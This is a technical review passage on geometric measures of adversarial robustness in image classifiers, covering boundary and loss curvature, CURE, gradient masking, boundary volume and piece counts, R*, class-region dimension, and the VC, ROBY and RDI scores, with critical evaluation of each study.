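The slope at a point doesn't show how quickly the slope itself changes, which is what curvature measures. For the decision boundary between two classes, let F be the difference between their scores, so that the boundary is where F = 0. At a boundary point z, the curvature in a direction v that runs along the boundary is

κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

where ∇F is the gradient of F at z and H is its Hessian, the table of second derivatives with one row and one column per pixel value. The reciprocal of κ is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction. A curvature of 0.5 corresponds to a circle of radius 2, and a curvature of zero to a straight line. The sign shows which way the boundary bends.

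Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both H and ∇F by ten, so κ stays the same. Boundary curvature therefore avoids the scaling problem that affects slope. But curvature describes only the boundary's shape, and even a perfectly flat boundary may be very close to the image, as in the calculation for random noise.

At each point, a boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of 3,071 perpendicular directions along it. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) measured them for two CIFAR-10 networks at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. The great majority were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions and markedly curved in only a few.

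The boundary curved along the same directions near different images. The researchers collected the directions of highest curvature at 100 training images and extracted what these had in common. Near new images, the boundary was also much more curved along these shared directions than along random ones. When drawn as pictures, the leading shared directions look like small striped patches, similar to the filters that detect edges.

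The networks are also more vulnerable to perturbations along these directions. *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, measures how much of various perturbations lies within the 200 leading shared directions. For random noise, the component in these directions has 25% of the perturbation's length, or 6% of its squared length, as expected for 200 directions out of 3,072. For adversarial perturbations, it has 60% to 64% of the length, or about 40% of the squared length. Noise confined to these directions changed far more labels than noise of the same size that avoided them.

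About 94% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in directions to which these networks barely respond, so decision-function roughness mostly misses their sensitivity to the shared directions. A tester could draw the noise from the shared directions instead, which would make label changes much more frequent at a given radius, but finding those directions requires access to the network's gradients.

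Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined more modern networks, including adversarially trained ones. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, up to 50 directions. They then searched for the boundary along random mixtures of these directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close to the image along the mixtures too.

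Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or ordinary accuracy did. The difference in curvature was clear along the 50 adversarial directions but smaller along random ones, so a curvature metric that samples directions at random would miss much of it. Paiton and colleagues derive their curvature formula in full, check it on simple surfaces of known curvature, and report that it corrects errors in earlier estimates. Their measurements support the general pattern of few curved directions and flatter boundaries after adversarial training, but the earlier estimates are less certain.

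Paiton and colleagues argue that their results contradict explanations of adversarial examples based on sharp protrusions of the boundary. Their results seem to conflict with the cones that Bell and colleagues inferred from the persistence of labels under noise, but both findings could be correct, because a region of wrong labels could be broad in the 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues studied and narrow in the rest. They chose those directions, under 2% of the 3,072 available, because the boundary is close there, whereas the noise in the persistence experiments spreads over all 3,072.

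*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) estimates curvature without gradients, using only predicted labels. Across standard and robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it finds a connection between boundary curvature and robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard. As with the slope table, the standard models could produce this trend by themselves, because they have almost no robust accuracy.

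### Curvature of the loss

Researchers can measure the curvature of the loss around the image instead of the curvature of the boundary. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in a set of perpendicular directions. These values depend on the scale of the scores, unlike boundary curvature.

The Hessian can be useless for measuring curvature because many networks have piecewise linear scores, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Moosavi Dezfooli therefore measures how much the gradient changes over a small step of fixed length h and divides by h. The result includes changes in slope where linear pieces meet within that distance. Like a perturbation radius, h has to be reported with the curvature.

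The thesis shows why curvature matters for attacks. Suppose that there are two classes and that the loss must rise by c before the label changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image and ν the largest curvature. If the loss is close to quadratic and the gradient points in the most curved direction, the shortest perturbation that changes the label has L2 length

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

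When the gradient points in a different direction, this expression is only a lower bound on the length. The table uses c = 0.6, which corresponds to a network that gives the correct class a probability of 91%.

| Slope of the loss, ‖g‖ | Largest curvature, ν | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.11 |

With the slope fixed, raising the curvature to 100 shortens the perturbation sixfold. The last row shows that a slope measured only at the image can mislead. Cutting the slope to a tenth would lengthen the perturbation tenfold if the loss were linear, but at a curvature of 100 it makes almost no difference, because the loss steepens within a tiny distance.

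In trained networks, the gradient tends to point in the most curved direction. Moosavi Dezfooli measured this alignment on a scale where 1 is perfect, and found an average of 0.43 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples. Two random directions would score about 0.02.

That further training also sharply reduced the curvature, which narrowed the gap between single-step and multi-step attacks. At an L∞ radius of 4/255, the ordinary network had 38.0% accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, the direction that raises it fastest at the image is still a good direction at the edge of the allowed radius, so the extra steps add little.

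### Training against curvature

Adversarial training might produce low curvature as a side effect of something else that makes the network robust. To test this, Moosavi Dezfooli lowered the curvature directly, with a penalty called CURE (curvature regularisation). During 20 further passes through the training data, CURE adds to the loss a multiple of

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where L is here the loss and z is a direction of length 1 given by the signs of the gradient at the image x. The penalty is zero if the gradient is the same at both points. Penalising all directions equally would require many gradient calculations per image, so CURE uses the one direction in which the curvature is usually large.

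The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at an L∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training figures are from Mądry and colleagues' published results.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28×10, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

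CURE recovers most of the benefit of adversarial training without training on the labels of attacked images. It is the best evidence in this group that curvature itself affects robustness. The networks' curvature fell steadily during the extra training as their robust accuracy rose. The penalty takes only two gradient calculations, compared with about ten for a strong attack.

Curvature may not fully explain robustness. The thesis reports very similar curvature profiles for a CURE network and an adversarially trained one, yet CURE falls short of the published adversarial results by four to seven points. On SVHN, at a radius of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi Dezfooli suggests that higher-order effects or imperfect settings may account for the gap. CURE may also have changed the margins and slopes, since its penalty doesn't hold them fixed.

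The loss has to be the one that decides the label. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024), Chen, Huang and colleagues trained networks to have a flatter loss for their saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the label. This changed how easily an attacker could manipulate the maps but did not affect robustness to label changes.

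### The flat region past the boundary

If an attack continues after the label has changed, the loss can have low curvature at images the classifier already gets wrong. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) measured the sharpness of the loss at every step of ten-step PGD attacks at 8/255 on four architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step, around the point where the label changed, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising.

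Their measure concerns the weights of the last layer, not the pixels. It is the squared length of those weights multiplied by the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to them. For a single image, that sum equals

Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²,

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and φ is the list of activations that enter the last layer. The formula explains much of the pattern. At the boundary between two classes, both probabilities are about one half and the first factor is 0.5. Once the wrong class has a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.02. If the activations keep the same length, sharpness falls 25-fold because the network has become confident, and the formula doesn't contain the true label.

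The region that Walter and colleagues call an uncanny valley is flat in the sense that its curvature is low, but the loss can still be steep there. When the network is confidently wrong, the loss is roughly equal to the wrong class's lead over the right one. It therefore rises steeply as that lead grows, but in a nearly straight line, which has almost no curvature.

Adversarial training moved the flat region farther from the image. Walter and colleagues trained networks against attacks with radii from 1/255 to 8/255, then attacked them with 20 steps at 12/255. Sharpness fell later in the more robust networks, and in those trained at 6/255 or above, the attack stayed in sharp regions throughout. With 50 steps at 24/255, the attack reached flat regions in those networks too.

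A measure of local slope or curvature can't serve as a safety check on the inputs of a network in operation, because the network's output can be equally flat around an unaltered image that it confidently labels correctly and a strong adversarial example that it confidently labels wrong. The measure is more useful around labelled test images, provided the tester knows how weights relate to pixels.

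Walter and colleagues supply a condition for that. The part of the network before the last layer, which turns pixels into activations, must have a limited slope, Λ. They also assume that the activations have length at least r and that training has reached a minimum of the loss. A change of L2 length δ to the image then raises the loss by at most

δ²Λ²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmΛ⁶/(24r³),

where κ is here the sharpness, k is the number of classes and m is the number of activations. Flat weights help only if Λ is small. Doubling Λ makes the first term four times as large and the second 64 times, so a network with flat weights and a steep front end gets almost no protection from the bound.

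Opazo's objection that the derivation drops a slope term, which need not vanish for individual images, also applies to this version. To test how much the omission matters, Opazo perturbed the last-layer activations of five CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 images. When the change was a thousandth of the activations' length, the missing term was typically more than ten times the curvature term that the bound keeps. Opazo's repaired bound restores the slope term, and it held in all 71,680 measurements. It was close to the true rise for very small changes and about 38 times too large for changes of 1%. Applying the repaired bound to images still requires dividing by a slope for the front of the network, so flatness in the weights does not remove the need to measure smoothness in the inputs.

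In their later paper, Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness protects only the immediate neighbourhood of an image. They argue that for a classifier to stay robust farther out, the loss has to curve sharply away from the data. This is hard to reconcile with a penalty on curvature, unless the penalty acts only close to the image, as CURE's does with its short step h.

Weight flatness correlates most strongly with robustness when the loss is measured under attack. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* reports correlation coefficients of 0.85 and 0.87 across trained models, depending on the type of coefficient. But a tester has to run attacks to compute that loss, so the measure can't serve as a proxy that replaces them.

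### When the gradient hides the boundary

The loss can be flat around an image even when misclassified inputs are nearby. PGD then has no useful direction to follow and fails to find them. This is gradient masking, which *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes as an incorrect estimate of the gradient that makes a model appear more robust than it is.

Multiplying a network's scores by ten can make the slope of the loss almost zero without moving the decision boundary. In a two-class network with a margin of 4 and a margin slope of 20, the slope of the loss is about 0.36. After the multiplication, the margin is 40 and the margin slope is 200, but the slope of the loss is less than 10⁻¹⁵. This happens because the loss barely changes with the margin when the network is very confident. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it would still work in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors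 can wipe out a gradient this small.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* found this in networks that read marks on scanned ballots. Some of the trained networks gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, and the computed gradients were zero. The limited precision of the arithmetic caused this, and an attack with a modified loss overcame the problem.

Masking can also come from a step before the classifier. If a program rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, small changes usually have no effect on the scores. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the scores jump at the rounding thresholds. A tester who measured slope or curvature at the image would record zero for both.

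*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. Under a 400-step PGD attack with a large radius, every defence failed except one. The attack on that defence did about as well when random noise replaced the gradient, so the gradient had provided no information. The large radius is part of the test because an attack that can change an image almost beyond recognition and still fails is probably at fault.

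A more common check uses an attack that needs no gradient, such as SPSA, which estimates a direction from how the output responds to small random changes. Because SPSA has less information than PGD, it should do worse, and if it does better, PGD's gradients are probably misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran this comparison on two neural networks and a range of kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to training images. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one of them, and the exception showed gradient masking.

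CURE passed the same check. The larger network's accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under PGD with 40 or 100 steps, so its flat loss wasn't causing PGD to miss errors that SPSA could find. This is evidence against masking, but because SPSA is the weaker attack, it doesn't rule masking out.

Gradient masking is a particular problem for slope metrics because the search for the steepest slope usually follows gradients too. Yang and colleagues measured both slope and robust accuracy with ten gradient steps, so a network with masked gradients could score well on both, and each result would seem to support the other. They reached similar conclusions with a stronger attack, but it also followed gradients. A proven upper bound on the slope avoids this problem because it holds even at steep places that a search can't find.

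## The size and complexity of the boundary

Slope and curvature describe a classifier at one point. Another family of metrics measures how large the whole decision boundary is or how many pieces it has. Researchers hope that a simple boundary will also be stable, but two studies seem to disagree about this. One found that adversarial training removes pieces from the boundary, and the other found that it makes the boundary more complex.

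### Measuring length by thickening a line

In two dimensions, the size of a boundary is its length. A straight line through the centre of a disc of radius 1 has a length of 2 inside the disc. A zigzag along the same route, with sides at 45 degrees to it, has a length of about 2.8. To compare the lengths without tracing the lines, we can thicken each line into a strip that extends 0.01 on each side. If we scatter random points over the disc, about 1.3% will land in the strip around the straight line and 1.8% in the strip around the zigzag, in proportion to their lengths. The strip has to be thin compared with the bends, because a thick strip covers small teeth completely and its area doesn't reflect their extra length.

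The same idea works in higher dimensions. Hermann Weyl's 1939 tube formula gives the volume of the space within ε of a smooth surface as 2ε times the size of the surface, plus terms in higher powers of ε that depend on curvature. For CIFAR images, the size of the decision boundary is a 3,071-dimensional volume. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates it up to a constant factor.

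1. Choose a region of image space and draw a random point from it.
2. Attack that point with the fast gradient sign method, and count it if the label changes within L∞ distance ε.
3. Repeat for 100,000 points. The share counted is the estimate.

They propose three regions:

- all possible images
- a cube around each training image, which allows every pixel value to vary by up to δ
- the same kind of cube around points on the boundary, found by repeatedly halving the line between two training images of different classes

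With 100,000 points, the standard error is at most 0.16 percentage points, however many pixels the images have. The estimate is still a lower bound, because a single-step attack can miss a nearby boundary. Far from the data, the gradients were often close to zero, and Burfitt and colleagues left out the results for the whole space because they considered them too noisy.

The attack measures L∞ distance, whereas Weyl's formula needs L2 distance. Burfitt and colleagues prove that for a flat boundary in a random direction, the ratio of L2 to L∞ distance is nearly constant in high dimensions, so switching norms only rescales the result. They give the ratio as about 0.80, which is impossible because the L2 length of a change is never smaller than its L∞ size. The proof omits a factor of √n, where n is the number of pixel values, and the correct ratio for a CIFAR image is about 44. The ratio is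 still nearly constant for random directions, but gradients in trained networks aren't random. If one network's gradient is concentrated in a few hundred pixel values and another's is spread over the whole image, the two networks can have the same boundary volume but different scores.

### Boundary volume and accuracy

Burfitt and colleagues tested small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks had one hidden layer of 100 units or, for CIFAR-10, three layers of 1,024 units each. The convolutional networks had two or three convolutional layers. The team varied the dropout rate in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each setting.

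In the convolutional networks, the volume around training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On MNIST with one training method, for example, accuracy peaked at a dropout rate of about 0.4 and the volume was smallest at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off at 0.3, and the volume was smallest between 0.2 and 0.3. The volume around boundary points generally rose with dropout, so it did not track accuracy.

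The fully connected networks followed no single pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy coincided with a maximum of the volume around boundary points, but on CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three minima. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best networks occur at turning points of one volume or the other. This is weak evidence, because when both maxima and minima of two volumes count, some turning point is likely to fall near the best accuracy by chance.

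They expect the boundary's geometry to affect robustness but report no experiment on it, and they use the attack only to measure distance. If δ shrank to zero, the volume around training images would become the share of those images that a one-step attack can change, so measuring it would itself be an attack test. They used a δ of 0.05 for convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, which puts a typical sampled point at an L2 distance of 1.6 from its training image, about three times the common attack radius. The score therefore measures how close the boundary comes to very noisy images.

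In *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, Lezeau and Lotz (2026) bound the probability that a random point is unstable, using the volume of the region within a given distance of the boundary. They divide a point's distance from a chosen centre by its distance from the boundary, and prove that the probability of this ratio exceeding t is at most a constant divided by t. For one class of networks with a single hidden layer, the constant grows as wⁿ, where w is the number of hidden units and n is the number of inputs. With 100 hidden units and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, wⁿ is 10¹⁵⁶⁸, so the theorem gives no useful bound for an image classifier.

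### Counting flat pieces

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces. The number of flat pieces, like the curvature of the boundary, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, found a way to count the pieces exactly. Their method rewrites a two-class network as the difference between two convex functions, each the maximum of many linear functions. The boundary is where the two convex functions are equal, and each of its pieces comes from one pair of linear functions. The computation grows too quickly for large networks, so they used two-dimensional data. The table shows averages over ten networks trained to separate two interlocking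 spirals.

| Training | Boundary pieces | Accuracy | Robustness to random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 377 | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| With random noise | 272 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 99.4% | 98.9% |

On an easier task, the counts were 43, 41 and 36, in the same order. Piwek and colleagues conclude that having fewer pieces is associated with greater robustness. But they measured robustness only against random noise, and on the spirals accuracy rose along with robustness. The ordinary networks sometimes missed the shape of the spirals, so some of their surplus pieces may have been in the wrong place. The count also gives a tiny kink the same weight as a long straight stretch.

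A related measure, local complexity, describes the score function near the data, including places where no label changes. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define it as the average density of kinks in a network's output around the data, after adding slight random noise to some of the weights. They trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images for a long time. Late in training, local complexity fell and robustness to attack rose.

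Patel and Montúfar's explanation is that low local complexity limits the average slope of the output near the data. The limit also depends on how steep the later layers are, and in some of their other experiments slope and complexity did not rise and fall together. They set out to explain earlier experiments in which the kinks moved away from the data and collected around the decision boundary as training continued. A count of kinks over the whole space could miss this change, because the kinks have moved but not necessarily disappeared.

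### A bent boundary that is safer

Suppose class A has one training image, at the point (0, 0), and class B has two, at (−2, 0.5) and (2, 0.5). A horizontal line at height 0.25 separates the classes, and no other line that separates them stays farther from all three images. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training image. Its boundary consists of two steep lines, one on each side of A's image, that meet in a corner at (0, 4.25).

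| | Straight boundary | Bent boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces | 1 | 2 |
| Length within 3 units of A's image | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| Length within 1 unit of A's image | 1.9 | 0 |
| Distance from each image | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Label-change rate around A's image at radius 0.5 | 33% | 0% |

The bent boundary has more pieces and almost twice the length over the larger disc, but none of it comes within one unit of an image. It therefore has higher global complexity (size or number of pieces over a large part of the space) but lower local irregularity (label changes and bends within the perturbation radius of an image). The rule that rough classifiers are vulnerable concerns local irregularity, so it can hold even when the more robust classifier has the more complex boundary.

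*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) makes the same comparison with trained networks. Its plots show three ReLU networks with much simpler boundaries than a nearest-neighbour classifier, but the nearest-neighbour classifier has larger margins and is more robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) gives a more extreme example, though it measures complexity by computing time rather than the shape of the boundary. It constructs a task in which one input number reveals the label, but a small perturbation can destroy that information. An ordinary classifier can read the number, while a robust classifier has to work out the label from the other inputs, which by assumption takes exponentially more computation.

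If complexity is unrestricted, a robust boundary need not be far from the boundary that minimises ordinary error. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, for two classes, the greatest distance between the best robust boundary and the ordinary one is at most proportional to ε or to √ε, depending on how regular the ordinary boundary is. Earlier results showing a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy relied on restricting classifiers to simple families.

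### Do robust networks have more complex boundaries?

The three-image example also illustrates the method in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022). Class A's image is 2.06 from the nearest image of class B but only 0.5 from the line segment that joins B's two images. If a classifier must assign label A to every point within 0.5 of A's image, A's region reaches the segment, so no straight line can separate that region from B's images.

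For an image with d pixel values, Kienitz and colleagues take the d nearest training images of another class, because a single flat surface can normally separate one point from d others. They then measure the distance from the image to the convex hull of these neighbours, which is the set of all their weighted averages. R* is the smallest of these distances in the dataset. At any larger radius, the boundary must bend around at least one image to keep the labels unchanged. R* depends only on the data, so a tester can compute it before training a network. It is a cautious estimate of when the boundary must bend, because if the other class's images can move too, a flat boundary already fails at half the distance.

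On CIFAR-10, Kienitz and colleagues found 132 hull points that were each closer to the original picture than half the smallest distance between classes. They took 13 robust networks from RobustBench, retrained the same architectures with ordinary training, and recorded each network's label at these points. In the four pairs they report in detail, the robust networks kept the original picture's label at 79% to 94% of the points, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary ones. A network that keeps this label at a hull point and also labels the neighbours correctly must have a bent boundary there. They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

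The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the pieces were not counted and the 132 points come from about 450,000 combinations of a picture and another class. An ordinary network could have fewer bends at these points and many more elsewhere. Robust networks also generally keep their labels over longer distances, so the result partly restates that they are robust.

This result is compatible with the falling counts on the spirals. Adversarial training can both add bends that take the boundary around the data and remove unnecessary bends. On the spirals, ordinary training produced many unnecessary pieces, so adversarial training lowered the total. The three-image example has none to remove, so the total can only rise.

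Measurements on larger networks fit this account but do not settle it. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training also flattens the boundary where it crosses the line between two test images. But in most cases it also increased the number of classes that could be reached from an image along the 50 directions they searched. A boundary can therefore be flatter where they measured it and still separate more pairs of classes nearby. Burfitt and colleagues also found that, as dropout rose in convolutional networks, the volumes they measured at first fell around training images but rose around boundary points. A direct test would need to measure global complexity and local irregularity in the same robust image classifiers, and no study here has done so.

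### R* as a limit on the training radius

Yang and colleagues used half the smallest distance between classes as their limit. Kienitz and colleagues argue that this is too large for harder datasets. All distances below are L2.

| Dataset | Half the smallest distance between classes | R* |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

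The SVHN figures are uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 1.003 and 0.525. For CIFAR-10, most of the 132 hull points are blurred pictures with no recognisable object, as expected of an average of many photographs. Training a network to classify such a blur as "truck" adds a wrong label. Kienitz and colleagues therefore propose R* as the largest useful radius for adversarial training.

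R* is too strict as a practical limit. By the paper's own calculation, changing 340 of a CIFAR picture's 1,024 pixels by 8/255 exceeds R*, yet adversarial training at 8/255 is common and improves robustness. R* comes from the single worst picture, and a perturbation of that length leads to a blur only if it points towards the hull. Adding the 132 points to the training set did not measurably change test accuracy.

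A larger experiment added 26,608 hull points. Each point had its picture's label and lay less than half as far from that picture as the picture's nearest neighbour in another class. Ordinary test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell, as did accuracy under defocus blur, from 69% to 65%, but accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 52% to 60%. When the points had the neighbours' label instead, ordinary test accuracy rose. R* is more useful as a warning that one radius may not suit every image than as an upper limit for the whole dataset.

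### The dimension of a class region

The size of the region of image space that a classifier assigns to a class is a different property from the shape of the region's border. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the class's probability until it passes 90%.

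They measure the dimension of up to a million such samples with the participation ratio,

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, but it gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

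For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently assigns vastly more images to a class than a person would. They argue that a region with so many dimensions passes close to every image, which makes adversarial examples hard to avoid.

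Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 in the most robust networks. The regions were also farther from random starting points in more robust networks. Robust ImageNet models followed the same trend. Samples from most regions looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks showed recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

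The correlation covers a wide range of networks, but the participation ratio describes how the sampled pictures vary, not the dimension of the region in the usual sense. If a network's probabilities vary continuously, every input in the region has a small neighbourhood that also belongs to it, so the true dimension is 3,072 for every network. How the pictures vary depends on how far they had to move from the initial noise. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value for the ordinary network, so its samples may have moved so little that they were still essentially noise. If so, the ratio and the distance to the region largely measure the same thing.

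A region's dimension and volume do not determine how rough its boundary is. A classifier that sorts pictures into "light" and "dark" by their average brightness divides image space into two halves. Both halves have a participation ratio close to the maximum, but the boundary between them is flat. Shrinking a region towards its centre reduces its volume without changing its participation ratio.

The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks typically give the correct label on CIFAR-10 a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. The sampler has to push a robust network well beyond its usual confidence, which moves the pictures farther from noise and could lower the participation ratio by itself. The threshold also makes the region depend on the scale of the scores. Repeating the comparison after rescaling all 18 networks to the same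 average confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

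## Scores computed without perturbing the image

Most of the metrics described so far require a tester to alter images and rerun the network, often thousands of times. Another group of scores requires less computation. The tester runs the network once on each unaltered test image and estimates stability from the outputs or internal activations, without using true labels. These scores do not directly measure how the network responds when a pixel changes, so they are useful only if they rank networks correctly by stability.

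### Volatility in Certainty

Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, start from each image's certainty δ, the highest predicted probability minus the second highest. This is a margin measured in probabilities. They sort the certainties of N test images from lowest to highest and compute

VC = (1/0.6N) Σₖ (ln(δₖ₊₁/δₖ))²,

where k runs over the middle 60% of the sorted list. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. A low VC means that neighbouring certainties are nearly equal.

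Suppose five images have certainties of 0.40, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. With so few values, we can average over all four pairs of neighbours.

| Neighbours | Ratio | Logarithm | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| 0.50 and 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.470 | 0.221 |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 1.125 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 1.056 | 0.054 | 0.003 |

The average is 0.072, and about three quarters of it comes from the jump between 0.50 and 0.80.

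VC measures irregularity across a dataset, not around an individual image. Two neighbours in the sorted list might be a truck and a frog that are far apart in image space, and the calculation uses no points around either. Dividing all five certainties by ten leaves VC at 0.072, although every image is now close to a tie. Five images with a certainty of 0.01 each would have a VC of almost zero, the smoothest possible result. The trimming also removes the 20% of images with the lowest certainty, which are probably the closest to the decision boundary.

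VC also depends on the number of images. If the certainties follow a smooth distribution, using ten times as many images makes the gaps about ten times smaller and VC about 100 times smaller, so scores are comparable only between test sets of the same size.

Hemmati and colleagues tested a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they drew sets of 1,000 images and replaced up to 100 images in each set with images altered by the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack, at a radius of 0.1. As the number of altered images rose, accuracy fell and VC rose. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of VC was about −0.94 for both MNIST networks and −0.89 for the CIFAR-10 network. With 5% of the images altered, the rise in VC was already statistically significant.

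In a second experiment, they altered all 10,000 test images and raised the radius from 0 to 0.03 in small steps. The correlations were −0.95 and −0.99 on MNIST and −0.85 on CIFAR-10. They also followed one network through training on clean images. The correlation was −0.88 once accuracy exceeded 50%, but only −0.13 before that.

These correlations are high partly because each experiment follows a single network while the researchers add more altered images or strengthen the attack, which changes both accuracy and VC. Any score that rose or fell steadily with those changes would correlate strongly with accuracy. Average certainty is simpler and might do as well, but the paper doesn't test it.

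Training may explain the rise in VC. The networks were trained on softened labels that give the true class a probability of about 0.9, so a well-trained network's certainties cluster at a high value. Images altered by a one-step attack probably scatter them. A longer attack may not scatter them, because it can leave the network confidently wrong, as Walter and colleagues found with PGD. VC could then stay low while accuracy collapses.

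VC may still be useful for detecting that a stream of unlabeled images has changed. An experiment to show this would also have to measure false alarms from harmless changes. The published results do not show that a network with a lower VC is harder to attack, because none of the correlations compares one network with another.

### Distances in feature space

ROBY and RDI use a network's features, the activations in one of its last layers. Each image becomes a point in feature space, and images with the same predicted label tend to form a cluster. The idea behind both scores is that images in tight, widely separated clusters lie farther from the decision boundary.

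Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, measure the average distance from a cluster's points to its centre, and the distance between the centres of each pair of clusters. For classes j and k, the score is

ROBYⱼₖ = Aⱼ + Aₖ − Dⱼₖ,

where A is the normalised spread of a cluster and D is the distance between the two centres. Averaging over all pairs gives the network's score, and a lower score should mean greater robustness. One formula in the paper subtracts the spread from one, which would reward loose clusters, but its step-by-step algorithm uses the spread itself.

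Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, object to the way ROBY normalises distances, which rescales them so that each network's smallest becomes 0 and its largest 1. Distances of 2, 4 and 10 in one network and 9.2, 9.4 and 10 in another both become 0, 0.25 and 1, so the scores of the two networks are no longer comparable. RDI, the Robustness Difference Index, avoids this step. It is

RDI = (B − W) / max(B, W),

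where W is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its cluster, and B is the average distance from the cluster centres to their common centre. If B is 10 and W is 4, RDI is 0.6. Higher values should mean greater robustness. Multiplying all the features by ten leaves RDI unchanged, which is an advantage over a raw slope.

Neither score accounts for how far a change in the pixels moves the features. Two networks with identical clusters have the same RDI, even if the same small change to an image moves its features 1,000 times as far in the second network. The second network's boundary could then be 1,000 times closer to the images.

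### How the two scores ranked networks

Chen and colleagues trained ten architectures on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and attacked them with PGD. The correlation between ROBY and the attack's success rate ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the dataset and the norm. In every case, ROBY ranked all ten networks correctly.

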